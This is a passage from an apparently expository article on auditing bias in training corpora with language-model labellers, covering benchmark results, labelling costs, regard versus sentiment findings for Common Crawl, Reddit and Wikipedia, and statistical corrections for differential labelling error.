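The case for fine-tuning is also weaker than it appears from the table, because the test texts came from the same twelve datasets as the training texts. Several of those datasets consist of filled-in sentence templates, and DeBERTa scored 1.00 on two of them. Results on posts that people wrote unprompted are a better guide to web text. On RedditBias, a set of Reddit comments, DeBERTa scored 0.85 and Llama 3.1 with examples scored 0.80. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts, their scores differed by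 at most 0.01.

Majumdar and colleagues also checked whether the models detected bias against some groups more reliably than others. For each model, they compared the axis with the most missed cases to the axis with the fewest. The gap was 43 percentage points for Llama 3.1 without examples, 27 with examples, and about 20 for the fine-tuned models in the table. The models were consistently less accurate on bias about nationality and physical appearance. If a model misses more of the abuse aimed at foreigners, an auditor could conclude that a corpus treats them better than it does.

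Texts that target two groups at once, such as a joke demeaning Black women, were even harder for the fine-tuned models. DeBERTa's miss rate on texts targeting both gender and race differed by up to 31 points from its rate on texts targeting only one. For Llama 3.1 with examples, the difference was 9 points. Only about 12% of the biased texts had more than one target, which may have left the fine-tuned models with too few to learn from.

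### Newer models

The prompted models in that benchmark are now well behind the best available. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 18 labelling tasks. They compared the results with published scores from 2023 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large.

The old classifier still beat the best new model on 9 of the 17 tasks for which it had a score. On implicit hate speech, it had a macro F1 score of 0.63 and the best new model had 0.60. On emotion, the scores were 0.72 and 0.62. Macro F1 averages the F1 for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On stance, however, the best new model scored 0.76 and the old classifier 0.36. Larger and newer models have closed much of the gap, but a researcher with good training labels may still do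 better with a small classifier.

The study also covered decision models, which companies began selling in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of text. This avoids the errors that occur when a program misreads a written reply and records the wrong label. The first commercial decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, by a median of about 0.12, and cost a median of 44 times less.

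One sensible way to use Jev's probabilities is to keep the labels it is confident about and send the remaining items to a stronger model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the stronger model, median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. But Jev can be overconfident. On a task about empathy in peer support, it was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items and got only 38% of those right.

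In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) studied why prompting falls short by replacing the original models in 24 published papers with Jev, using each paper's definitions and tests. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's labels. When Jev did worse, the most common reason they found was that the annotators had followed a convention that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one set of hateful posts, for example, "Incitement to Violence" included posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

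Regard depends on conventions of this kind. The word "negative" alone doesn't convey Sheng and colleagues' distinction between being fired and being laid off. Writing such conventions into the prompt may not be enough. In Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments, doing so raised scores by 2.5 points out of 100, while an automatic search for better questions, guided by labelled examples, raised them by 14.4.

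A few hundred labels therefore help a lot. With 500 training labels and a further set for validation, fine-tuning an open model with 27 billion parameters closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev's first attempt and the original papers' methods. The search for better questions closed 72%, and fine-tuning a small model such as RoBERTa closed 59%. Two annotators can label 500 passages in a few days, which is well worth doing for a project that intends to label millions.

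Commercial models also make results harder to repeat. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed. A company can also alter or withdraw its model at any time.

### Distillation

Udagawa and colleagues had Mixtral label the regard in 50,000 relevant sentences for each of their 97 keywords, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on those labels. The training method is standard, but labelling with a language model let them train on far more examples than people could have labelled.

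The small model reached an F1 of 0.91 when each individual label counted equally (micro average) and 0.82 when each label category did (macro average). The lower macro score probably means that the model is less accurate on the rarer labels, which include negative regard, the label that matters most here. An F1 of 0.91 implies that roughly 9% of the labels were wrong by the test's standard, which is a lot when the highest negative share for any racial or ethnic group was just over 20%.

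Two versions of Mixtral checked the labels in the test set, and one of them had also written the training labels. The F1 therefore mostly measures how closely the small model matches Mixtral, rather than how accurate its labels are. Suppose Mixtral labels neutral sentences about blind people negative because it associates blindness with misfortune. The small model would learn to do the same, which would raise its score if the versions that checked the test set shared the bias. Training on millions of sentences can average out Mixtral's random errors, but the small model would still learn the consistent ones.

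A few hundred sentences labelled by people would show how serious this is, but the team collected human labels only for its relevance filter.

Distillation is worthwhile only when there is a lot of text to label. Udagawa and colleagues used at most 100,000 sentences per keyword in their published analysis, twice as many as Mixtral had already labelled for training. Distillation would help far more with labelling the whole of Common Crawl.

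### The cost of labelling 527 million posts

ISAAC contains 527,060,919 posts. At the speeds Majumdar and colleagues measured, labelling them one at a time would take

527,060,919 × 0.013 seconds ≈ 79 days with RoBERTa-base

527,060,919 × 0.591 seconds ≈ 9.9 years with Llama 3.1 (70B) and ten examples

In practice, a team would label many posts at once. Hemmatian and colleagues had up to 20 graphics processors, which could cut the first figure to about four days and the second to six months. The comparison is rough because the large models in the benchmark ran on a remote service and the small ones ran on the team's own hardware.

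Most researchers would pay a provider to run a large model, so the price matters more than the time. The table shows the estimated cost of labelling all of ISAAC, based on the costs that Ibrahim and Zaki measured in September 2026. Their tasks included some long conversations and documents, so short Reddit posts might cost less.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 texts | Cost for 527 million posts |
|---|---|---|
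| Jev | $0.027 | $14,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.055 | $29,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.856 | $451,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $6.08 | $3.2 million |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $7.90 | $4.2 million |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score across the main tasks (0.67), though it was not the most expensive model. Gemma had a median of 0.61 at a fifteenth of the price.

Putting several texts into one prompt costs less because the instructions aren't repeated for every text. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on 3,962 tweets that trained research assistants had labelled. With 100 tweets per prompt, token costs fell by more than 80%, and six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A similar saving would bring Gemini's bill for ISAAC down to about $90,000. The saving would be smaller for long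 posts, since the instructions make up a smaller part of each prompt. Larger batches are risky with some models. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 percentage points of accuracy once batches reached several hundred tweets or more.

Batching may also distort comparisons between groups. On one of the four tasks, sorting tweets by topic, several models became more accurate as batches grew, possibly because the other tweets clarified the boundaries between categories. If a model's label for a post depends on the other posts in its batch, posts about Muslims may be labelled differently when batched alone than when mixed with posts about other groups. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the groups together before labelling.

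For many purposes, though, there is no need to label everything. If 20% of the posts about a group are negative, a random sample of 10,000 will give a share within about 0.8 percentage points of that figure 95 times out of 100:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) ≈ 0.008

ISAAC covers twelve groups, two for each of its six distinctions. Labelling 10,000 posts about each group, or 120,000 in total, would cost about $950 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $100 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even without batching. The margin of error covers only sampling error, so a larger sample won't correct for a model that mislabels posts about one group. But a researcher who labels 120,000 posts instead of 527 million can spend the savings on human labels to find such mistakes.

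Udagawa and colleagues propose removing negative sentences from a training corpus. An auditor who does this can't label only a sample, because deciding whether to keep a sentence requires a label for it. This is the strongest reason to use a small model, whether people or a larger model labelled its training examples.

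## Comparing groups, and what three corpora show

Once every passage has a label, a researcher sums up each group's labels in one number and compares the numbers. Different numbers can rank the same groups differently. Suppose people write about two groups, A and B, as follows:

| Group | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The difference in negative share is ten percentage points, and A comes out worse. Many researchers instead count a positive label as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, and compare the averages. With that coding,

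mean sentiment = positive share − negative share

This is 0.10 for A and 0 for B, so A scores better. Both results are correct. People write about A with more feeling, both positive and negative, and a reader who saw only one of the numbers would miss that.

Sentiment tools use different scales, so researchers often convert scores to standard deviations. A standardised score, z, is a passage's distance from the average passage:

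z = (score − mean of all passages) / standard deviation of all passages

Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups in a similar way:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / pooled standard deviation within the groups

For the groups above, d is 0.10 / 0.59, or 0.17, which is small by convention. But d depends on which standard deviation you divide by. Suppose the average sentiment of text about a politician has a standard deviation of 0.1 across politicians, while the sentiment of single passages has a standard deviation of 0.6. A gap of 0.06 between two parties can then sound substantial (d = 0.6, using the standard deviation across politicians) or trivial (d = 0.1, using the one across passages).

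### Common Crawl: words and regard

A negative share reveals nothing about the content of the negative passages. Udagawa and colleagues therefore also score single words, using two ratios. The frequency ratio compares a group with others of its kind, such as the seven racial and ethnic groups in their list:

frequency ratio = chance that a sentence about the group contains the word / average of that chance over all the groups

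The regard ratio looks only at the sentences about the group that contain the word:

regard ratio = share of those sentences with a given regard label / average share of the three labels

The word's score for that label is the smaller of the two ratios.

As an invented example, suppose "smuggler" occurs in 8 of every 1,000 sentences about a group, against an average of 2 per 1,000 over all the groups. The frequency ratio is 4. Suppose also that 80% of the group's sentences with "smuggler" have negative regard. The shares of the three labels add up to 100%, so their average is always one third, and the regard ratio is 0.8 / (1/3) = 2.4. The negative score is therefore 2.4. If all of those sentences were negative, the regard ratio would be 3, so no word can score above 3, however often it occurs.

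Taking the smaller ratio excludes words that are common but harmless, and words that are negative but no more typical of this group than of others. However, the score never compares regard between groups. "Murdered" could score high for one group because it occurs often there, even if sentences with "murdered" are just as negative about everyone else. The team also scored only words that were among the 20,000 most frequent for every group, so an insult used almost exclusively for one group would probably be excluded. When the team tested the method on nationalities, even the 500 highest-scoring words included fewer than half of the stereotypes on a published list.

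These are some of the words near the top of each list in Udagawa and colleagues' results:

| Group term | Highest frequency ratio | Highest negative score | Highest positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| arab | palestinian, israeli, syrian | terrorist, assaults, wounded, bomb | generosity, poets, hospitality |
| black | bipoc, starbucks, unarmed, brutality | fatally, cops, breathe, shot | uplifting, oprah, pulitzer |
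| white | supremacist, collar, privileged, settlers | supremacist, racists, mob, pleaded | hunters, kid, loving |

A few heavily reported events seem to account for many of the words. "Starbucks" probably comes from the 2018 arrest of two Black men in a Philadelphia branch, and "breathe" from "I can't breathe", which Eric Garner and George Floyd both said as police officers killed them. The negative list for "white" also includes "roof", presumably from the name of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015.

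The labelling model probably gave negative regard to many victims of violence or injustice, which would make the negative shares for Arab and Black people too high. The negative list for "black" includes "breathe" and "falsely", and the Arab list includes "wounded" and "civilians". These words suggest sentences about victims, although some of the sentences may describe attackers or suspects. Under Sheng and colleagues' definition of regard, which the team largely followed, a killing does not lower regard for the victim.

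White people still had the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. With up to 100,000 sentences per group, sampling error would be about a quarter of a percentage point, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

### Reddit: the sentiment of posts

Hemmatian and colleagues standardised and averaged the scores from VADER, TextBlob and Stanza, so zero is the average for their sample and a score below zero means more negative sentiment than average. The table shows the scores for each distinction, excluding posts that match keywords for both groups.

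| Distinction | Marginalised group | Counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Black: −.21 | White: −.04 | −.17 |
| Ability | Disabled: −.14 | Abled: +.01 | −.15 |
| Body weight | Fat: +.02 | Thin: +.15 | −.13 |
| Sexuality | Gay: +.10 | Straight: +.22 | −.12 |
| Age | Old: +.09 | Young: +.03 | +.06 |
| Skin tone | Dark-skinned: +.07 | Light-skinned: −.06 | +.13 |

Posts about Black, disabled, fat and gay people are more negative than posts about their counterparts. The gaps are small next to the variation between posts. A random post about Black people is more negative than a random post about white people roughly 55% of the time. The sample has about 10,000 posts per comparison, probably enough to rule out chance for every gap except the one for age.

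Scores can be compared only within a distinction, such as race or sexuality. Posts about gay people score higher than posts about white people, but this doesn't show that Reddit users prefer gay people to white people, because race is an angrier subject. In a larger sample, Hemmatian and colleagues found that anger was the main emotion in 26.6% of posts about race, while posts about sexuality were more often neutral than those on any other distinction.

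The team predicted that posts about the marginalised group would be more negative, and used this prediction to test whether the sentiment labels were valid. The prediction held for four of the six distinctions. This is a weak test, because a sentiment tool biased against those groups would pass it too.

Nobody has explained the two reversals. The one for skin tone is more surprising, since many of the people Reddit users call dark-skinned are Black. Perhaps "dark-skinned" tends to come up in compliments and make-up advice, and "black" in political arguments. If so, a group's score depends as much on the words people use for the group as on the group itself.

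### Why the results for race disagree

In Common Crawl, text about white people has the highest share of negative regard, but on Reddit, posts about white people are less negative than posts about Black people.

One possible reason is that the two corpora contain different kinds of writing. The source of a text can change the gap in sentiment between groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, by counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Sentiment differed between the two terms by 7.5% in C4 as a whole, by 4.5% in its *New York Times* articles, and not at all in its Al Jazeera articles.

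But the difference between Reddit and Common Crawl can't fully explain the results for race. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used TextBlob to score sentences with racial terms in a range of training corpora, including C4 and two others drawn from Common Crawl. In every corpus, sentences with "black" were more negative than those with other demographic terms. Text from Common Crawl therefore gives the same result as Reddit when researchers measure sentiment instead of regard.

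TextBlob gives the word "black" itself a negative score. Resende (2024) reports in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis* that TextBlob scores "You're black" at −0.17 and "You're white" at 0, while VADER scores both at 0. This may also help explain why TextBlob's default method rated a poem celebrating Black life the most negative in the collection in the Scholars' Lab's *Poems with Pattern and VADER Part 1 Quincy Troupe*.

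The same quirk could account for part of the gap on Reddit, because TextBlob supplies a third of each post's score. Suppose TextBlob's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. In a post where "black" is the only word with a score, the word alone would lower the three-tool average by

(0.17 / 0.2) / 3 ≈ .28

which is more than the whole gap of .17. In a post with five scored words the effect would be about .06, since TextBlob averages them. Replacing every group term with a neutral word before scoring would show how much of the gap remains.

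Other evidence suggests that some of the gap between groups would remain without the group term's own score. *The Pile* (2021), which introduces a large collection of training text, scored the words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", so the term's own score should matter much less. "Black" still had the lowest average of the racial terms, at −0.15. The words most typical of it included "unarmed", "criminal" and "scary".

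The difference between regard and sentiment is a more promising explanation. Reports of racist violence, like the mosque report, are negative in sentiment but lower regard only for the attackers. The following invented corpus of 800 passages shows how far apart the two labels can be:

| Passages | Number | Regard | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White attackers and Black victims, with both groups named | 100 | Negative for white people, neutral for Black people | Negative |
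| Black victims of an accident or of someone whose race goes unmentioned | 100 | Neutral | Negative |
| Hostile remarks about Black people | 20 | Negative | Negative |
| Everyday mentions of Black people | 280 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Everyday mentions of white people | 300 | Neutral | Neutral |

In this example, regard is negative in 100 of the 400 passages that mention white people (25%) and in 20 of the 500 that mention Black people (4%). Hemmatian and colleagues' method of measuring sentiment excludes the 100 passages that name both groups. Sentiment is negative in 120 of the 400 remaining passages about Black people (30%) and in none of the 300 about white people. The results for Common Crawl and Reddit could therefore both be right, even if the two corpora were identical. Regard is negative more often for white people here, even though the writers express hostility only toward Black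 people.

The Reddit comparison leaves out posts that name both groups, so it excludes a post about a white officer shooting a Black man but counts one about the shooting of "an unarmed Black man" towards the score for Black people. The slurs among ISAAC's keywords probably lower that score further.

The marked use of "white" probably raises the figure for Common Crawl. The words most distinctive of "white" there, such as "supremacist" and "privileged", come from discussions of race. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported a similar pattern in text generated by Gopher, an early large language model. Nouns that occurred with "White" included "racist" and "racism", while those with "Black" were more varied, such as "hair", "beauty" and "police". Because a model generated this text, it is only indirect evidence about the web. Markedness alone can't produce the disagreement, because it should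 lower the score for white people whichever label one uses. In the Pile and on Reddit, that score is still higher than the one for Black people.

Crime reports contribute too. Udagawa and colleagues instructed Mixtral to count illegal activities as a reason for negative regard, and "pleaded", "guilty", "raped" and "murdered" are all on the negative list for "white". The instruction is reasonable for judging how a sentence portrays one person, but when a researcher adds up the labels, each report that describes a burglar as white lowers the apparent regard for white people in general.

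Finally, Mixtral may label similar sentences differently depending on the group. It might be less likely to label a sentence about a suspect negative when the suspect is Black than when the suspect is white. The words on the Black list suggest the opposite error, that Mixtral gave negative labels to sentences about Black victims. Without human labels for regard, nobody can tell which tendency is stronger.

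The existing evidence shows that the corpus is not the only cause of the disagreement and that the choice of label is a likely cause. It does not show how much of the 20% for white people comes from marked use, crime reports or how Mixtral assigns labels, because each could raise the figure. Separating these effects would require having both people and models label the same sentences for regard and sentiment, then comparing the results with and without crime reports. Running the regard classifier on ISAAC's posts would be an easy first step.

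### Wikipedia: politicians of the left and right

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, compared political groups instead of social ones. Rozado took 1,628 terms from existing lists, most of them names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, and found the paragraphs that mention them in a 2022 copy of the English Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 labelled a sample of up to about 200 paragraphs per term. Rozado asked it how each paragraph used the term, so the labels are closer to regard than to sentiment, although he calls them sentiment.

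On average, names from the political right had more negative labels than names from the left. This held for recent American presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, state governors, prime ministers of Western countries, journalists and news organisations. Rozado describes the tendency as mild to moderate. There was no meaningful gap for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

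Bayer (2024) raised several objections in a review, also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, for *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run. Rozado had confirmed that words such as "prosperity" get positive scores and names such as Joseph Goebbels get negative ones, but apparently had not compared GPT-3.5's labels with human ones. Bayer reproduces seven labelled paragraphs about the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank. Four are labelled positive, although they mostly list people's jobs or describe the institute's mission. The one labelled negative reports that a trade union has clashed with the institute. These labels seem to fit the pattern that Chen and colleagues found in newer models, which often label neutral text as positive or negative.

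Such errors matter more if they are more common for one political side than the other, and Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, found evidence that they may be. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and had seven language models label the sentiment towards the person named. The models gave more negative labels to politicians of the right and far right, and more positive ones to those of the left and centre. Most of this pattern disappeared when the names were invented. GPT-3.5 was not among the seven models, but if it behaves similarly, it would have found some gap between left and right even in an even-handed encyclopedia.

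The model could still be biased against the right even though it showed no such bias for British MPs. Most of the 650 MPs are obscure, and a model with no information about a politician may treat the name much like an invented one.

A second analysis, which did not use a language model to label text, supports Rozado more strongly. Rozado trained word embeddings on Wikipedia's text and measured how close the political names were to words from a standard sentiment list. In most categories, names on the left were closer to positive words and names on the right were closer to negative ones, so part of the gap is probably in the text itself. But embeddings cannot distinguish an article that disparages a politician from one that reports a scandal.

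Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) later tested more directly whether Wikipedia takes sides. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, they gave four language models the full articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world and had them rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). An article that soberly reports a minister's fraud conviction could score 0 on this scale, while Rozado's method would probably count the same passage as negative.

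By this measure, Wikipedia showed no significant tilt toward the economic left or right. Its articles were slightly more positive about politicians whose parties support LGBT equality (0.077 points per standard deviation of party position) and, to a lesser extent, immigration. Ideology explained at most about 6% of the variation in ratings. The result partly supports Rozado's findings, on social issues, but it isn't a replication because the politicians, the question and the year of the text all differ. The ratings also depend heavily on the model. Claude rated 35% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 90% neutral.

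Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a third kind of label, stance. They used a classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals, and applied it to biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. On Wikipedia, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the biography's author seemed. This relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia.

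Few people would conclude that Wikipedia's editors take the side of whichever politician they are writing about. A biography of a conservative has to describe conservative positions, and Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot tell describing a position from endorsing it. For example, Wikipedia and Grokipedia each have a sentence on an abortion law that Ohio's governor signed. The classifier put the chance that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's, which calls the governor a "longstanding pro-life advocate".

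### Unequal scores without prejudice

Rozado's argument holds only if a neutral encyclopedia would give the left and right the same average score, and Bayer questions whether it would. Wikipedia's policy is to represent the views in reliable sources proportionately, so if those sources are more critical of one party, a faithful article will be too. A conservative might answer that editors choose their reliable sources unfairly. Most of Rozado's lists are American, and a balance that seems fair to American voters may look lopsided to English speakers elsewhere. Some coverage also reflects politicians' own conduct, so equal scores would be a sign of bias if one party's politicians had moved further from the centre or had more scandals.

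Differences in subject matter can produce a gap between social groups in a similar way. Suppose 60% of posts about illness are negative and 10% of posts about everyday life are, whoever the posts describe. If half the posts about disabled people concern illness, but only a tenth of the posts about abled people do, the negative shares are

disabled people: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

abled people: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

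The gap is 20 points, although writers treat the two groups identically within each subject. A similar difference in subject matter may explain the result for disability on Reddit. Sadness was the main emotion in 14.2% of the posts about ability. Hemmatian and colleagues tentatively attribute this distinctively high share to talk of hardship and illness.

Researchers can remove this effect by comparing posts on the same subject, but they may remove some real bias with it. If people mention a disabled colleague mostly to discuss the disability, the choice of subject is part of how they treat disabled people. Someone studying attitudes should therefore report the gap with and without the adjustment. An auditor has more reason to care about the unadjusted gap.

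It also matters whose feelings a passage expresses. A wheelchair user who complains about a broken lift adds a negative post to the total for disabled people. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) counted emotion words near group terms in several training corpora and found that fear occurred most often with "Muslim". That may include both other people's fear of Muslims and Muslims' fear of being attacked. The study also found more anger and sadness near terms for African Americans, and more fear and joy near terms for European Americans, but counting anger words can't distinguish anger at Black Americans from anger on their behalf.

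Prejudiced text can also receive a favourable score. Reddit posts about old people are slightly more positive than posts about young people, but a sentiment tool would count "what an adorable little old man" as praise, even though the man might not take it that way.

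## How labelling errors distort comparisons between groups

The labelling model's mistakes can also produce a gap between two groups. The size of this gap depends on the model's sensitivity and false positive rate for each group, and on prevalence, the true share of passages in a corpus that have a property such as a negative tone.

A passage can get the label in two ways. Either it has the property and the model recognises it, or it lacks the property and the model makes a mistake. Adding the two gives

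observed share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, reports figures that one can use to check this. Human annotators had labelled 43.0% of a sample of 500 tweets hateful. A small language model called Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets, which makes its sensitivity 68.4%, and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others:

0.684 × 0.430 + 0.239 × 0.570 ≈ 0.430

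Zephyr mislabelled 27% of the sample but still labelled exactly the right share of tweets as hateful, because it missed about as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. With these error rates, the errors cancel only when the true share of hateful tweets is close to 43%. If 10% of the tweets about some group were hateful, Zephyr would label 28% as hateful. Two groups with true shares of 10% and 43% would then seem to be 15 percentage points apart instead of 33.

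Another model, Mistral, missed only 5.1% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60.4% of the harmless ones. The formula gives 75.2%, which matches the share of all tweets that Mistral flagged as hateful.

### Kotte's audit of small models

Kotte tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six tasks from TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. The tasks were hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each model labelled every tweet four times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt was a plain instruction, one stressed safety and fairness, one told the model that it was a text-classification function without opinions, and one let it reason briefly before answering.

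The models failed in three ways, which Kotte suspects have to do with how developers train models to behave acceptably:

- **Leniency** is a reluctance to apply a harmful label. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the inoffensive ones.
- **Overcorrection** is applying a harmful label too freely, as Mistral did with hate speech. Qwen did much the same, wrongly flagging 53.3% of the harmless tweets.
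- **Neutrality bias** is a drift away from strong positions. Of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it. With the plain prompt, Zephyr found opposition in 27.9% and the other two models in 43.9%, an undercount of 24 to 40 percentage points.

Changing the prompt changed these figures but did not correct them. Mistral labelled 37.1% of the tweets as opposing abortion with the safety prompt and 53.9% when it could reason first. The second figure was the best result for any model and prompt, but was still almost 14 percentage points too low.

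The evidence for neutrality bias comes from a single topic, and the three models differ in too many ways to show that their training caused the bias. They are also small and old by current standards, and Kotte warns that larger models may err differently. The 19 newer models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested still made many mistakes, with macro F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.76 on stance, but an F1 score doesn't show whether a model overcounts or undercounts opposition. Determining that requires the model's sensitivity and false positive rate, preferably for each group separately.

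### Gaps that come from the labelling model

Suppose 20% of the passages about each of two groups, A and B, are negative, and the model correctly labels 85% of the negative passages about either group. But it wrongly labels more passages as negative for group B than for group A, perhaps because people often mention B alongside gloomy subjects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True negative share | 20.0% | 20.0% |
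| Sensitivity | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 12% |
| Negative passages correctly labelled, as a share of all passages | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Other passages wrongly labelled negative, as a share of all passages | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Observed negative share | 21.0% | 26.6% |

The gap of 5.6 percentage points comes entirely from differential error, which is labelling error whose rate differs between the groups being compared.

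When negative passages are a minority, a difference in false positive rates distorts the comparison more than an equal difference in sensitivity, because it applies to more passages. The seven-point difference in false positive rates applies to 80% of the passages and produces a gap of 5.6 points. A seven-point difference in sensitivity would apply to only 20% of them and produce a gap of 1.4 points. A 20-point difference in sensitivity, like the one Majumdar and colleagues found between kinds of bias, would produce a gap of four points.

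Error rates that are the same for both groups cannot create a gap, but they do shrink a real one:

observed gap = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true gap

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, illustrate how labelling errors can shrink the measured difference between groups. Their example is a classifier that detects half of the sentences that appeal to a value such as security and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the value appears in 14% of the sentences in party manifestos and 6% of those in news articles, the classifier flags 11.3% and 7.7%, which reduces a true gap of 8 percentage points to 3.6.

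They also compared real classifiers with expert labels on 14,569 sentences, where the error rates were not equal. The experts found appeals to excitement and novelty in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, a gap of 4.8 points. The gap was 8.5 points when the sentences were labelled by the main fine-tuned classifier, with its cutoff set to maximise macro F1. Under the labels from Gemma-2-9B, the best language model they tested, the appeals were instead more common in the news, by 3.2 points.

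A labeller can be accurate overall and still distort a comparison between groups if it makes more mistakes on one group than on the other. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a new drug causes a side effect, in which a program labels 10,000 patients' medical notes. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time and made its mistakes at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was right 93.6% of the time but missed 25% of the side effects among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the others, and its estimate was 0.37. A third was right 93.8% of the time but missed side effects mostly among the other patients, and its estimate was 1.43. The same kind of error would distort a study of bias that compares how often passages about different groups are negative.

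### Rare content

The false positive rate matters even more when the property is rare, as prejudice is in most web text. DeBERTa, the best model in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 22.5%. About 91% of its flags were correct, because most of the benchmark's texts were biased.

Now suppose the model labels a million web passages, of which 1% are biased. It correctly flags 9,530 of the 10,000 biased passages, and it wrongly flags 222,750 of the other 990,000. The share of flags that are correct is

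9,530 / (9,530 + 222,750) ≈ 4%

The model would flag 23.2% of the passages as biased. An auditor who deleted every flagged passage would lose more than a fifth of the harmless text. When the target content is rarer still, even an excellent detector can be wrong in a large share of its flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items break a platform's rules, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half the flags wrong.

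Labelling errors can also hide or reverse differences between groups. If 2% of passages were biased for one group and 1% for another, the observed shares would be 24.0% and 23.2%, a gap an analyst could easily dismiss. If the false positive rate were one percentage point higher for the group with fewer biased passages, that group would appear to have more of them.

### Inverting the error rates

If one knows how often the model errs, one can solve the formula for the prevalence:

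prevalence = (observed share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Applied to the two groups in the table, this recovers the true figures:

group A: (0.210 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.20

group B: (0.266 − 0.12) / (0.85 − 0.12) = 0.20

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. The researcher has to estimate the model's error rates by checking its labels against reference labels, usually assigned by trained people. The method requires separate error rates for each group and assumes that the rates in the reference sample also hold in the corpus.

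Using one set of error rates for every group saves work but can be worse than no correction. Averaging the two false positive rates in the example gives 8.5%. The corrected shares are then 16.3% for A and 23.7% for B, and the false gap grows from 5.6 points to 7.3. Correcting with shared rates enlarges every gap, including false ones, because it assumes that the model's errors have shrunk them. Yeste and Rosso found that it inflated differences between manifestos and news articles by a factor of up to 3.9.

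Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two AI models, using another model to judge whether their answers to biology questions were right. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models increased this apparent deficit to 33.0 points. The 95% interval around the corrected estimate excluded zero, so the wrong ranking would have looked statistically significant.

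Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a sensitivity only 0.09 above its false positive rate. The correction divides by this difference, which multiplies every error in the estimate more than tenfold. Fiedler advises researchers to report the difference for everything they compare, and to make weaker claims when it is small or varies across the comparison.

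The method also works poorly for rare content. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make a similar point. The study's classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. When the observed share is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which the study replaces with zero. Three errors in a small sample can therefore determine whether the estimated prevalence of a rare property is above zero.

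For the bias detector with a false positive rate of 22.5%, even 1,000 reference labels on unbiased passages would leave a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points around a prevalence of 1%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 50,000 labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

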